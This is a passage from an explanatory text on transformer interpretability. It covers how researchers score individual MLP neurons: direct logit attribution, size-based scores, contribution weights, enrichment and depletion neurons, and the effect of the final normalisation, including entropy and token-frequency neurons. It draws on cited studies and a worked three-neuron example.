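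This is good evidence that the edit works as a whole, but weaker evidence that the scores identify the right neurons, because Fu and colleagues mainly compared their method with other ways of editing or steering a model. To isolate what the scores contribute, one would also edit the same number of randomly chosen neurons, or remove a random direction from the chosen ones. One hint comes from their tuning runs, where editing every neuron with a positive score gave an average accuracy 1.5 percentage points lower than editing only the top quarter.

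### When two directions overlap

A neuron may score highly on a direction only because that direction overlaps with another one that the neuron writes along. Suppose (0,0,1) stands for formal language in our example. Legal texts tend to be formal, and the cosine between the "legal" and "formal" directions is 0.8. Neuron 2 writes (0,0,5), which is purely "formal", but it still scores 5 × 0.8 = 4 on "legal".

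We can correct for this by subtracting from "legal" the part it shares with "formal". That leaves (0,0.6,0), or (0,1,0) at unit length. On this direction neuron 2 scores 0 and neuron 3 scores 1, so the ranking reverses. To make this correction, we need to know which other concepts to control for. Gerstner and Schütze point out that some overlap is unavoidable, since a model represents many more concepts than the stream has dimensions.

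Removing one direction from a neuron's output can also change how much the neuron writes along others. Removing "legal" from neuron 2 changes its output vector from (0,0,10) to (0,−4.8,3.6), and its write from (0,0,5) to (0,−2.4,1.8). The neuron had no direct effect on B's logit before the edit, but now it lowers that logit by 2.4.

Overlap can also come from the texts used to find the direction. In SWEET, each altered problem both contained an extra condition and led to a wrong answer, so the difference between the two versions can't separate the presence of a condition from its misuse. The token-level direction's top tokens included *also*, *given*, *additionally* and *mention*, which fit either reading. Adding altered problems that the model still solves would help tell the two readings apart.

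Jalal-Kamali checked for a similar problem by training a probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that had not produced any of the responses. This probe predicted the large model's clarifying questions with 72% accuracy. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that ambiguous prompts led to more of these questions, and any competent model represents ambiguity. The 87% accuracy of the probe on the large model therefore partly reflects the prompts rather than the model's decision.

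### Testing whether the model uses a direction

A direction can be present in the stream without affecting the output. The final stream in our example is (2,1,5), so "formal" is its largest component. A probe could easily detect it, but neither unembedding direction has a component along it, so it doesn't directly affect the choice between A and B.

Adding or removing the direction during a run is a better test. Jalal-Kamali took the difference of means between prompts that led to clarifying questions and other prompts, and added multiples of it to the stream at layer 40 of Llama's 80 layers. On 50 test prompts, the rate of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0% with the strongest negative push to 86% with the strongest positive one, compared with 40% without any push.

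Removing the direction showed whether the model's ordinary behavior depended on it. At every layer, Jalal-Kamali replaced the stream h with h − (h · d) d, then repeated the experiment with a random direction as a control. The two halves of the prompts took turns as the test set:

| Intervention | Clarifying questions, first half | Clarifying questions, second half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
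| Fitted direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in one half and 44 in the other, but hardly affected how often the model asked for clarification. A change in the text is poor evidence that a direction matters, so researchers need to measure the behavior itself.

Removing a random direction is still a fairly weak control, because in 8,192 dimensions such a direction typically accounts for only about 1% of the stream's length, and the fitted direction may account for much more. A stricter control would remove a direction that represents an unrelated concept and is just as strong in the stream. Interventions can also create effects through directions that the model doesn't normally use, a known risk when patching a subspace.

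Even if the model uses a direction, a particular neuron's push along it may not matter. The experiment removed everything the model had written along the direction, and one neuron's share of that could be negligible.

### Neurons that add to or remove what they read

The directions a neuron reads are another useful reference, and finding them requires only the model's weights. Comparing them with the output vector shows whether the neuron tends to strengthen or remove what it detects.

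Neurons that remove information were known from older models. In 2023, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied when neurons activate in OPT, a family of ReLU models. Gerstner and Schütze report that Voita et al. found neurons in early layers that detect specific tokens and then suppress them, which counteracts repetition. A ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, so its output vector must point against what it removes.

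Gated neurons are harder to classify because they have two sets of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze calculated the cosines between a neuron's gate weights, linear input weights and output vector. They defined six classes, treating a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5:

| Cosine of linear input weights and output vector | Gate weights aligned with output vector, in either sense | Gate weights not aligned |
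|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

The sign of the gate weights' cosine doesn't matter here, because the sign of a gated neuron's stored output vector is arbitrary. An enrichment neuron detects a direction and adds more of it, and a depletion neuron detects a direction and reduces it. The conditional versions do this to one direction depending on whether another is present. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and the linear input determines the amount and sign. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a new direction.

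Gerstner and Schütze describe the threshold as permissive, since at a cosine of 0.5 only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input direction. But 0.5 is far above chance, because the cosine of two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

The scheme was applied to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons wrote along a direction they read, and this share rose to about 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons, which dominated the early-middle layers of all 12 models. The median cosine between linear input weights and output vector was positive in those layers and negative near the end of every model.

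This late shift is a tendency across many neurons, and the last layers are not mostly depletion neurons. In OLMo 7B, fewer than 900 of 352,256 neurons were depletion neurons, while about 122,000 were conditional enrichment neurons. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle neurons add related information to concepts, as a step towards recalling facts, and that the late ones remove information that isn't needed for the next prediction. They had not yet tested this by ablation.

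### One enrichment neuron and one depletion neuron

Two neurons from OLMo 7B illustrate the signs of the cosines. Neuron 4737 in layer 28 is an enrichment neuron for *review*. Its output vector has a cosine of 0.71 with its linear input weights and 0.50 with its gate weights. Neuron 9634 in layer 31 is a depletion neuron for *again*. Its output vector points away from *again* and has a cosine of −0.85 with its linear input weights and 0.72 with its gate weights.

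If these alignments were perfect, the neurons would behave as follows:

| Neuron | Amount of its token in the stream | Gate value | Linear input | Activation | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *review* | 3 | 2.86 | 3 | 8.6 | Towards *review* |
| *review* | −1 | −0.27 | −1 | 0.27 | Towards *review* |
| *again* | −3 | 2.86 | −3 | −8.6 | Towards *again* |
| *again* | 1 | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 | Towards *again* |

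The *review* neuron pushes hard when the stream already points towards *review*. Its largest activation in the texts that Gerstner and Schütze examined was 13.75, at the line break between an e-book's description and a section of reviews.

In its perfect form, the *again* neuron pushes hard toward *again* when the stream points away from it, and so depletes "minus *again*". When *again* is weakly present, the gate value is slightly negative, which reverses the neuron's usual role, and it adds a little more of what it detects. The neuron therefore never pushes against *again*. Gerstner and Schütze saw this small negative activation in real text, such as at the word *once*, where *again* was a plausible continuation.

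The real neuron also had positive activations, up to 5.12, which push against *again*. These can occur because its gate and linear input weights aren't exactly opposite (their cosine is −0.72), so the stream can contain evidence for and against *again* at once. They often came at punctuation before words like *meanwhile* or *instead*, where the neuron may help rule out the similar word *again*.

Depletion is therefore different from token suppression. Another OLMo neuron, 10900 in layer 29, is in the conditional depletion class but promotes *these* when *these* is missing from the stream and words like *nowadays* are likely, which fits the phrase *these days*.

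### What the weights leave out

The weights don't show how often a neuron's gate is open, and the neuron's role can reverse when it isn't. When its gate is open, a conditional enrichment neuron adds to the direction it reads, but when the gate input is negative, it subtracts a little from that direction.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured the combined effect in ten gated models. They counted a gate as closed if its input was zero or negative. They also defined strengthening neurons more loosely, as any whose output vector points even slightly towards their linear input weights. Between 53% and 91% of neurons in the layers they studied were strengthening, but between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. The many small subtractions outweighed the additions, so MLP layers reduced an average direction in the stream by 15% to 46%. They still amplified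 between a fifth and a third of individual directions.

To test whether closed gates were the cause, they continued training Qwen2.5 0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The average reduction fell to 2%, compared with 29% in a copy trained normally, though the model's predictions became less accurate. A layer full of neurons that look like enrichers can therefore shrink most of what it reads. Conditional enrichment neurons may still enrich the few concepts for which their gates open, but counting them doesn't show that they do.

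Weights are a better guide to which way a neuron pushes in models without gates. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained GELU models with up to 405 million parameters. In these models a stronger input raises almost every neuron's activation on average, so the weights alone are enough to tell whether a neuron writes with or against what it reads. About 83% of neurons in the largest models wrote against what they read, compared with half before training. Early-middle enrichment therefore seems specific to gated models.

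Cosines between weights are also an imperfect guide to meaning. The vectors (1,0) and (0,1) are at right angles, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1,1). Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and linear input weights were nearly at right angles but appeared to detect the same concept in two ways, which they call double checking. A neuron in a conditional class may therefore have no separate condition, and finding out requires examining the texts that activate it.

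## Why does the size of a neuron's contribution not show its effect?

To score a neuron along a direction, we first have to choose the direction. Many researchers skip this step and rank neurons by size, on the assumption that a neuron that adds more to the residual stream does more to the output. The weakness of this assumption is visible if we write DLA in terms of lengths and angles, using the fact that a dot product equals two lengths times a cosine:

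DLA to A minus B = length of the write × length of (u_A − u_B) × cosine of the angle between them

A size score contains at most the first of these factors. The length of a write sets a ceiling on the neuron's direct effect, and the cosine determines how much of that ceiling the neuron reaches and with which sign. In our three-neuron example, u_A − u_B is (1,−1,0), which has length 1.41:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
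|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute activation | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Length of output vector | 1 | 10 | 1.41 |
| Length of write | 2 | 5 | 1.41 |
| Ceiling on direct effect | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2 |
| DLA to A minus B | +2 | 0 | −2 |

Ranking the neurons by the length of the vectors they write therefore puts first the one neuron with no direct effect on the choice between A and B, except that it lengthens the stream, which matters for the final normalisation. Lengths are also never negative, so they don't show that neurons 1 and 3 push in opposite directions and cancel out.

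### Activation, output vector and write

Absolute activation measures how strongly a neuron responds to the input, not what it writes. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply a gated neuron's linear input weights by ten and divide its output vector by ten, its activation becomes ten times as large, but what it writes stays the same. Doing this to neuron 2 would raise its activation from 0.5 to 5 and move it from last place to first without changing the model's behavior.

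The length of the output vector has the same problem in reverse, since the rescaling would cut it from 10 to 1. The length also does not depend on the input, so ranking neurons by length gives the same order for every text, including texts on which the top neuron is inactive.

Multiplying the magnitude of a neuron's activation by the norm of its output weight vector gives the length of its write to the residual stream. This length stays the same if one is scaled up and the other is scaled down by the same factor. That makes it the most defensible of the simple size scores, but it doesn't show the direction of the write.

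### Size relative to the stream

Researchers worked out much of this for attention heads before applying it to neurons. A head's output is a sum of transformed token vectors, each multiplied by an attention weight. The attention weight is comparable to a neuron's activation, and the transformed vector to the neuron's output vector. Early studies looked only at the weights. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) instead measured the length of each weighted vector, a method called norm-based analysis.

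Kobayashi and colleagues applied this method to BERT, a model that fills in masked words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's attention heads give very large weights to the marker that separates two paragraphs, yet changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. This had puzzled researchers. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's transformed vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (the rank correlation was −0.69), so it contributed little. Someone who ranked neurons by activation alone could make the same mistake as the early studies.

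A contribution can be large compared with others in its layer and still be small compared with the stream. In a second paper, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, asked how much of a position's vector after an attention block comes from other positions. The answer for BERT depended heavily on what they counted:

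| Basis of the estimate | Average share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97% |
| Lengths of the vectors that attention adds | 85% |
| The same, counting what the stream already held | 22% |
| The same, with the block's normalisation | 19% |

For a neuron, the equivalent is the ratio of its write's length to the stream's length. This correction is useful when comparing layers, but a low ratio doesn't imply a small effect. In our example, neuron 3's write is about a quarter as long as the final stream. If we ignore normalisation, removing that write would raise A's lead over B from 1 to 3 and A's probability from 73% to 95%.

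Percentages based on lengths also aren't shares of the result, because the lengths of the writes don't necessarily add up to the length of their sum. The lengths of the three writes total 8.4, but the layer's total update, (1,1,5), is only 5.2 long because the writes point in different directions and partly cancel.

### Distance to the layer's output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, tried to bring direction into the score. They reasoned that a vector contributes more to a sum the closer it lies to that sum. Applied to the neurons of an MLP layer, their score would be

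score = length of the layer's output − distance from the write to that output

with negative scores set to zero and the rest divided by their total. They measured lengths and distances by adding up the absolute values of the coordinates, because a few coordinates in these models have huge values, which squaring would exaggerate. The drawback is that the result then depends on the stream's arbitrary coordinates.

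To compare distances with lengths, they used each to rank the words of a text, removed the top-ranked words and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. They used the ordinary straight-line measure for both scores to keep the comparison fair. On film reviews that BERT classified as positive or negative, the probability fell by 0.30 for distances and 0.13 for lengths. Distances also did better on the three other datasets and with two other models, so direction clearly matters, even when measured this crudely.

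In our example the layer's output is (1,1,5), and its length by this measure is 7. The distances from the three writes to the output are 7, 2 and 7, so neuron 2 gets the entire share and the others get none. A score of zero is hard to interpret because the write may oppose the output, be at right angles to it, or even point in exactly the same direction but be twice as long. We should expect such overshooting where writes cancel, because some neurons have to write more than the total to make up for those that push against it.

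### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, replaced the distance with a projection. For a sum o of several vectors, the contribution weight of one vector v is

c = (o · v) / (length of o)² = (length of v / length of o) × cosine of the angle between v and o

In an attention head, v is a transformed vector times its attention weight, so the contribution weight is the product of attention weight, relative length and cosine. The contribution weights of all the vectors add up to 1 because the vectors add up to o. A vector with a negative contribution weight pushes against the total.

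Contribution weights also show cancellation. Suppose the vectors (10,0) and (−9,0) sum to (1,0). Their contribution weights are 10 and −9, and weights this far outside the range from 0 to 1 indicate that large vectors are cancelling. The distance score would be zero for both vectors.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the method on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by the average absolute value of their contribution weights, set the vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Then they did the same with the bottom-ranked tokens. If a score is good, removing the top-ranked tokens should do a lot of damage and removing the bottom-ranked tokens should do very little. On maths problems, contribution weights beat attention weights and two length-based scores in both tests, for every model and at every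 removal rate. Adding the cosine improved the results more than adding the lengths did.

In a regression on Llama 3.1 8B that excluded the first token of each text, attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contribution weights. Attention weight times relative length accounted for 58%, and attention weight times cosine for 83%. These figures describe the score and are not evidence about the model's output, but they show how much information a score loses without direction.

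The first token is a special case that illustrates why short vectors can matter. Llama's heads give it 71% of their attention on average, but its vectors are short, so its average contribution weight is only 14%. Earlier researchers had concluded that it serves as a harmless place to put unneeded attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that its vectors point slightly against those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. When they gradually shrank these vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions steadily worsened. The vectors therefore matter together, but the experiment changed many at once and can't show that any single one matters.

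### The same idea for neurons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, applied a projection of this kind to neurons. They take the total update that an MLP layer adds to the stream at one token position and project each neuron's write onto it:

score = write · (layer's update / length of the layer's update)

The scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the length of the update, so dividing a neuron's score by that length gives its contribution weight. RACE averages the score over many token positions from one domain, such as programming, and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. Neurons rank highly if they consistently push the same way as the rest of their layer. Scores tend to be higher in later layers, so Wang and colleagues rank neurons only against others in the same layer.

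They considered projecting onto a token direction instead, as DLA does, but decided against it because a neuron in a middle layer may prepare information that only later layers turn into a prediction, and because later layers may erase what the neuron wrote. These are real weaknesses of DLA, but projecting onto the layer's update answers a different question. It identifies which neurons account for what the layer did as a whole, and much of that may be unrelated to the output we care about.

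Our example shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the layer's update | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 |
| DLA to A minus B | +2 | 0 | −2 |

Neuron 2 accounts for 93% of the update, but the update points mainly along the third coordinate, where both tokens' directions are zero. Neuron 3 has a share of zero because its push against the update along the first coordinate cancels its push with the update along the second.

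The parts of the neurons' writes that are at right angles to the layer's update cancel when we add up all the neurons, and Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for ignoring them. But once we remove a neuron, the other neurons' parts no longer cancel. Removing neuron 3, for example, changes the update from (1,1,5) to (2,0,5), which increases its length by less than 4% but triples A's lead over B.

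### Do the largest neurons matter most in practice?

The example is artificial, and size could still be a good guide in real models if large writes usually pointed in important directions. Yu and Ananiadou (2023) tested this in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, using questions with short factual answers, such as a country or a colour. They used 1,350 questions for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama 7B. For each question, they chose ten MLP neurons by a given score, set their weights to zero and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed.

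Their own score is how much the answer's log-probability rises when only the neuron's write is added to the stream at that point, calculated as in the logit lens. They compared it with seven others, including three size scores and the log-probability that the write alone gives the answer, which is similar to DLA.

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, later ran most of the same scores on GPT-2 large, but with ten hateful comments from Wikipedia discussions, where the model had to predict the last token. The table shows the average probability of the correct token after removing the ten neurons:

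| Basis for choosing the neurons | GPT-2 large, facts | Llama 7B, facts | GPT-2 large, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% | – |
| Length of output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% | 98.7% |
| Absolute activation | 8.6% | 22.9% | 0.7% |
| Length of write | 8.1% | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Log-probability from the write alone | 3.6% | 10.8% | 85.3% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% | 10.0% |

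On the factual questions, removing the neurons with the largest activations or the longest writes made the correct answer slightly more probable on average. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of these neurons promote competing answers. Removing neurons chosen by scores that take the answer into account cut its probability by about half. Size helped when combined with direction. When neurons were chosen for removal by how highly their output vectors ranked the answer, GPT-2's probability for the answer fell to 5.8%. When that score was multiplied by the absolute activation, the probability fell to 4.0%.

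The results for the comments were very different. Removing the neurons with the largest activations nearly eliminated the correct prediction. Removing those chosen by the score most similar to DLA had little effect, although that score had done well on facts. The studies do agree that the length of the output vector is useless by itself, and that the increase in log-probability identifies neurons that matter.

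Ten comments are a very small sample, so the larger study deserves more weight. But the effect on the comments was too large to dismiss, and the results can plausibly be reconciled. Kavuri and colleagues also took the neurons with the largest activations on one comment and removed them while the model read another, and the probability of the correct token still fell to 0.5%. This suggests that the model needs some of the neurons with the largest activations for many different texts. Removing them would then damage almost any prediction, so the damage would not show which way they push a particular one.

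The experiments with RACE fit this picture. Wang and colleagues chose five MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3 4B according to their activity on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, and set their activations to zero. The table gives the model's accuracy on MBPP+, on a second programming test called HumanEval+, and on average over four tests of mathematics and general knowledge:

| Neurons removed | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | Other tests |
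|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 83.5% | 77.1% |
| Largest average absolute activation | 81.8% | 3.7% | 74.4% |
| Highest RACE score | 74.3% | 0% | 75.6% |
| Most consistently opposed to the layer's update | 75.1% | 85.4% | 75.9% |

Absolute activation did almost as well as RACE at finding neurons that performance on HumanEval+ depends on. It also came close on mathematics in OLMo 3.1 32B. Removing the top 1% of MLP neurons for mathematics, except those that also scored highly on Wikipedia text, cut accuracy on a set of maths problems from 86% to 64% when neurons were ranked by absolute activation, and to 57% when they were ranked by RACE.

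The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that alignment with the layer's update measures importance. RACE gives no credit to neurons that push against the update, but removing them hurt MBPP+ about as much as removing the neurons with the highest scores. HumanEval+ also collapsed while MBPP+ fell only slightly, which is odd because both consist of short Python tasks. A general loss of programming ability should have affected both similarly, so the neurons may control something narrower, such as how the model lays out its answer.

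### When size is enough

Size scores are most useful when no particular output is in question. Someone shrinking a model wants to remove neurons that don't matter for any output, and a neuron whose writes are short on every text in a large sample is a sensible candidate. The maximum length matters as much as the average, because a neuron that is inactive on most texts may make a long write on the few where it is needed. Similar reasoning applies to attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone note that engineers have used the lengths of token vectors to decide which tokens a model can drop from memory.

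Size can also narrow down a search for neurons with a direct effect. The length of a neuron's write limits its direct effect, so we can exclude any neuron whose limit is below the smallest effect of interest. A neuron that remains doesn't necessarily have a large effect. The excluded neurons may also still matter indirectly, because a later neuron may respond strongly to a short write.

We also can't discard short writes in bulk just because each one is small. A thousand writes of length 0.1 move the stream by only about 3 if they point in random directions, but by 100 if they all point the same way. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured small subtractions through closed gates that were aligned enough for this to matter.

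Size scores take much less computation than methods that use gradients, but so does projecting onto a fixed direction. Wang and colleagues measured two gradient methods on Qwen3 4B, and these took about 144 times as much computation as running the model itself. Projection needs only one dot product per neuron, calculated once, and the activations, which the model computes anyway. So if we know which tokens or which concept we are interested in, there is little reason to settle for size.

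## How does the final normalisation change a neuron's effect?

Neuron 2 in the three-neuron example writes the longest vector, but its DLA to A minus B is zero. Removing it would still more than double A's lead, because the model normalises the final stream before computing the logits, and neuron 2 accounts for most of that stream's length. The scores so far left out this normalisation.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

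Normalisation keeps the stream at a standard size, which makes training more stable. A transformer typically normalises the stream before each attention block and MLP layer reads it, and once more before the unembedding. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream x by its root mean square:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)

Here d is the number of dimensions, γ is a learned vector with one weight for each coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. GPT-2 and Pythia use the older LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean m of the coordinates, then divides by their standard deviation s, and also adds a learned vector β:

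LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / s + β

In practice, both formulas include a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Everything here except the division is linear, so researchers can move it into the neighbouring weights without changing the model's output. This is known as folding. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, set out the usual steps:

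- **Learned scale.** Multiply each token's unembedding direction by γ, entry by entry. The dot product of this new direction with the divided stream equals the old dot product with the fully normalised stream.
- **Learned shift.** β adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, whatever the input, so it becomes a constant that belongs to no neuron.
- **Mean.** Subtracting the mean removes whatever the stream holds along the direction (1,1,…,1). Subtracting from each unembedding direction the mean of its own entries has the same effect on the logits.

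The last step is separate from centring the unembedding matrix over the vocabulary, which subtracts the average direction of all tokens.

Failing to fold γ into the unembedding can give the wrong sign for a neuron's effect on a token. Suppose a token's unembedding direction is (1,1,0) and a neuron's output vector is (1,−2,0). Their dot product is −1, so the neuron seems to suppress the token. If γ is (3,1,1), the folded direction is (3,1,0) and the dot product is +1, so the neuron promotes the token.

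After folding, the only step left is to divide by a single number, the scale. This step can't be folded because the scale depends on the whole stream and differs from one token position to the next.

### Freezing the scale

Since every write helps to determine the scale, no part of a logit strictly belongs to one neuron. The usual solution is to take the scale from the original run and treat it as a constant. All writes are then divided by the same number, and their scores add up to the model's real logits:

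frozen DLA to A minus B = a × (u_A − u_B) · w / scale

In our example, we use RMSNorm without learned weights. The final stream is (2,1,5), so the scale is √(30/3), or 3.162. The normalised stream is (0.632, 0.316, 1.581), and A leads B by 0.316, which gives A a probability of 58%. The frozen scores are +0.632 for neuron 1, 0 for neuron 2 and −0.632 for neuron 3. The rest of the model contributes +0.316, and the four scores add up to A's lead.

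Removing a neuron changes the scale too:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen score | +0.632 | 0 | −0.632 |
| A's lead after removal, with the scale frozen | −0.316 | 0.316 | 0.949 |
| Stream after removal | (0,1,5) | (2,1,0) | (3,0,5) |
| New scale | 2.944 | 1.291 | 3.367 |
| A's real lead after removal | −0.340 | 0.775 | 0.891 |

Without neuron 1, B leads by 1 before normalisation. The stream is also slightly shorter, so we divide by 2.944 instead of 3.162, and A's lead after normalisation is −0.340 rather than −0.316. Without neuron 3, A's lead before normalisation rises from 1 to 3. Neuron 3 had shortened the stream by partly cancelling neuron 1's write, so removing it increases the divisor, and A's lead after normalisation is 0.891 rather than 0.949.

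Removing neuron 2 leaves A's lead before normalisation at 1, as the neuron's zero score implies. But the scale falls to 1.291, so A's lead after normalisation rises to 0.775 and its probability rises to 68%.

The frozen scores and the real result are related by a simple formula:

real lead after removal = lead predicted with the scale frozen × (old scale / new scale)

Both scales are positive, so the change of scale can widen or narrow the gap between two tokens but can't change which is ahead. Neuron 2 therefore narrows the gap whichever token is ahead. If B had been ahead, removing neuron 2 would have increased B's lead.

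Normalisation also changes what the logit lens shows for this layer. A leads by 1 both before and after the layer without normalisation, but with it A's lead falls from 1.732 to 0.316, and its probability from 85% to 58%, because the layer lengthens the stream.

One might expect the frozen score to be accurate for any short write, since a short write barely changes the scale. But its effect on the logits is also small. For a write much shorter than the stream,

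effect on A's lead ≈ frozen score − A's lead × (stream · write) / (length of stream)²

The last fraction is the write's contribution weight in the final stream. Halving the write halves both terms on the right, so the relative error stays the same. The frozen score is reliable when the second term is much smaller than the first. Whether it is depends on the write's direction and on how far ahead A already is.

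### Entropy neurons

Some real neurons behave like neuron 2. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model when they looked at neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so those that remain are probably useful. Yet this neuron had the most uniform effect on the logits of any in the model, with scores that hardly varied from token to token.

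As Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron's activation to increasingly high values, the scale of the final LayerNorm rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. The output's entropy also increased, meaning that the model spread its probability more evenly over the tokens. They called the neuron an entropy neuron. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.89) and lowers the entropy.

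They also saw cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, possibly because a write shortens the stream when the stream already points strongly the other way. For example, if neuron 2 added (0,0,5) to a stream that contained (0,0,−5), it would shorten the stream and make the model more confident.

Forcing an activation to an extreme value doesn't show what the neuron does on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues therefore replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token. They made this measurement twice:

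1. They recomputed the scale after the replacement. This gives the total effect, TE.
2. They kept the scale from the original run. This gives what they call the direct effect, DE, which leaves out the path through the normalisation.

They averaged the size of each change over many tokens and used 1 − DE/TE as the share of the effect that passes through the normalisation. They chose last-layer neurons because the output of these neurons doesn't feed into any later head or neuron.

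We can try this on our example by removing neurons rather than averaging them, and measuring A's lead instead of the loss. The shares are 4% for neuron 1, 100% for neuron 2 and −10% for neuron 3. A negative share means the change of scale offsets part of the direct effect, so these figures aren't shares in the ordinary sense.

In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. The direct and total effects didn't differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed greatly for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect went through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, compared with only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

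Frozen DLA therefore seems adequate for most last-layer neurons, but for a few it misses most of their effect. Those few also affect the output by routes other than the normalisation scale, particularly in Pythia and Gemma.

### Directions the unembedding barely reads

A long vector can have surprisingly little effect on the logits. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and only 768 stream dimensions, so there are easily enough unembedding directions for every part of the stream to matter. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find a set of perpendicular directions and measure how strongly the unembedding matrix passes each one on to the logits. The strengths dropped sharply to almost zero around the 755th direction. The last dozen or so directions form what they call an effective null space, and the six entropy neurons write almost entirely within it.

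This suggests that entropy neurons can be found from the weights by calculating what fraction of each neuron's output vector's length lies in the null space. In both GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B, the last-layer neurons with the largest fractions also had the largest shares of their effect acting through the normalisation. For Llama 2 7B, the researchers counted the weakest 40 directions as the null space.

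They suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero, makes a null space more likely to form. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the one trained with it had lower strengths, especially in the weakest ten or so directions. Differences in training could help explain why entropy neurons are stronger in some models than in others, but this comparison covers only one small model.

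### What entropy neurons do on ordinary text

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small appears to hedge the model's predictions. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average. This slightly lowered the loss on tokens that the model already predicted well, and raised it on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model gave a high probability to *otherapy* after *Mes*, but another token followed, and the neuron was active and reduced the loss.

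Its effect was largest on repeated text, where a model can become very confident. The researchers took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one immediately. During the repeat, they limited the neuron's activation to its average from the first reading, which cut the output's entropy by up to 70%. For repeated phrases in natural text, the reduction was up to 20%.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence through the logits themselves. When a model is unsure, its predictions tend to move towards each token's overall frequency in ordinary text. The researchers represented this tendency as a direction in logit space, whose entry for each token is the logarithm of that token's frequency minus the average of these logarithms over all tokens.

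To test whether a neuron acts along this direction, they again replaced its activation with the average and measured the loss. They then repeated the measurement after restoring the part of the logits along the frequency direction to its original value. For the clearest cases in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, restoring this part made the change in loss about 60% smaller. They call these neurons token-frequency neurons.

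One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, moves the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies when its activation rises. Its output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, favours common tokens even more than their frequency warrants, so the neuron has to suppress them to correct the predictions.

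Frozen DLA includes this kind of effect because the effect doesn't depend on the scale. But it is spread over the whole vocabulary, so it is easier to see in all the scores together than in the top tokens, as with partition neurons.

### Models without LayerNorm

A more radical solution is to remove the division from the model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, the average standard deviation across tokens.

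Replacing all the normalisation layers at once ruined the model, so the researchers replaced them one at a time, starting with those for the MLP layers and ending with the final normalisation. They trained the model a little further after each replacement. They also penalised differences in standard deviation between token positions, which made the training more stable. The whole process took 300 to 800 training steps, depending on the size of the model.

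On a filtered collection of texts, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the original models, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 2.5% to 9% lower. The largest model failed badly on a few unusual texts that the filter had excluded. These raised its average loss on the unfiltered collection to 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's.

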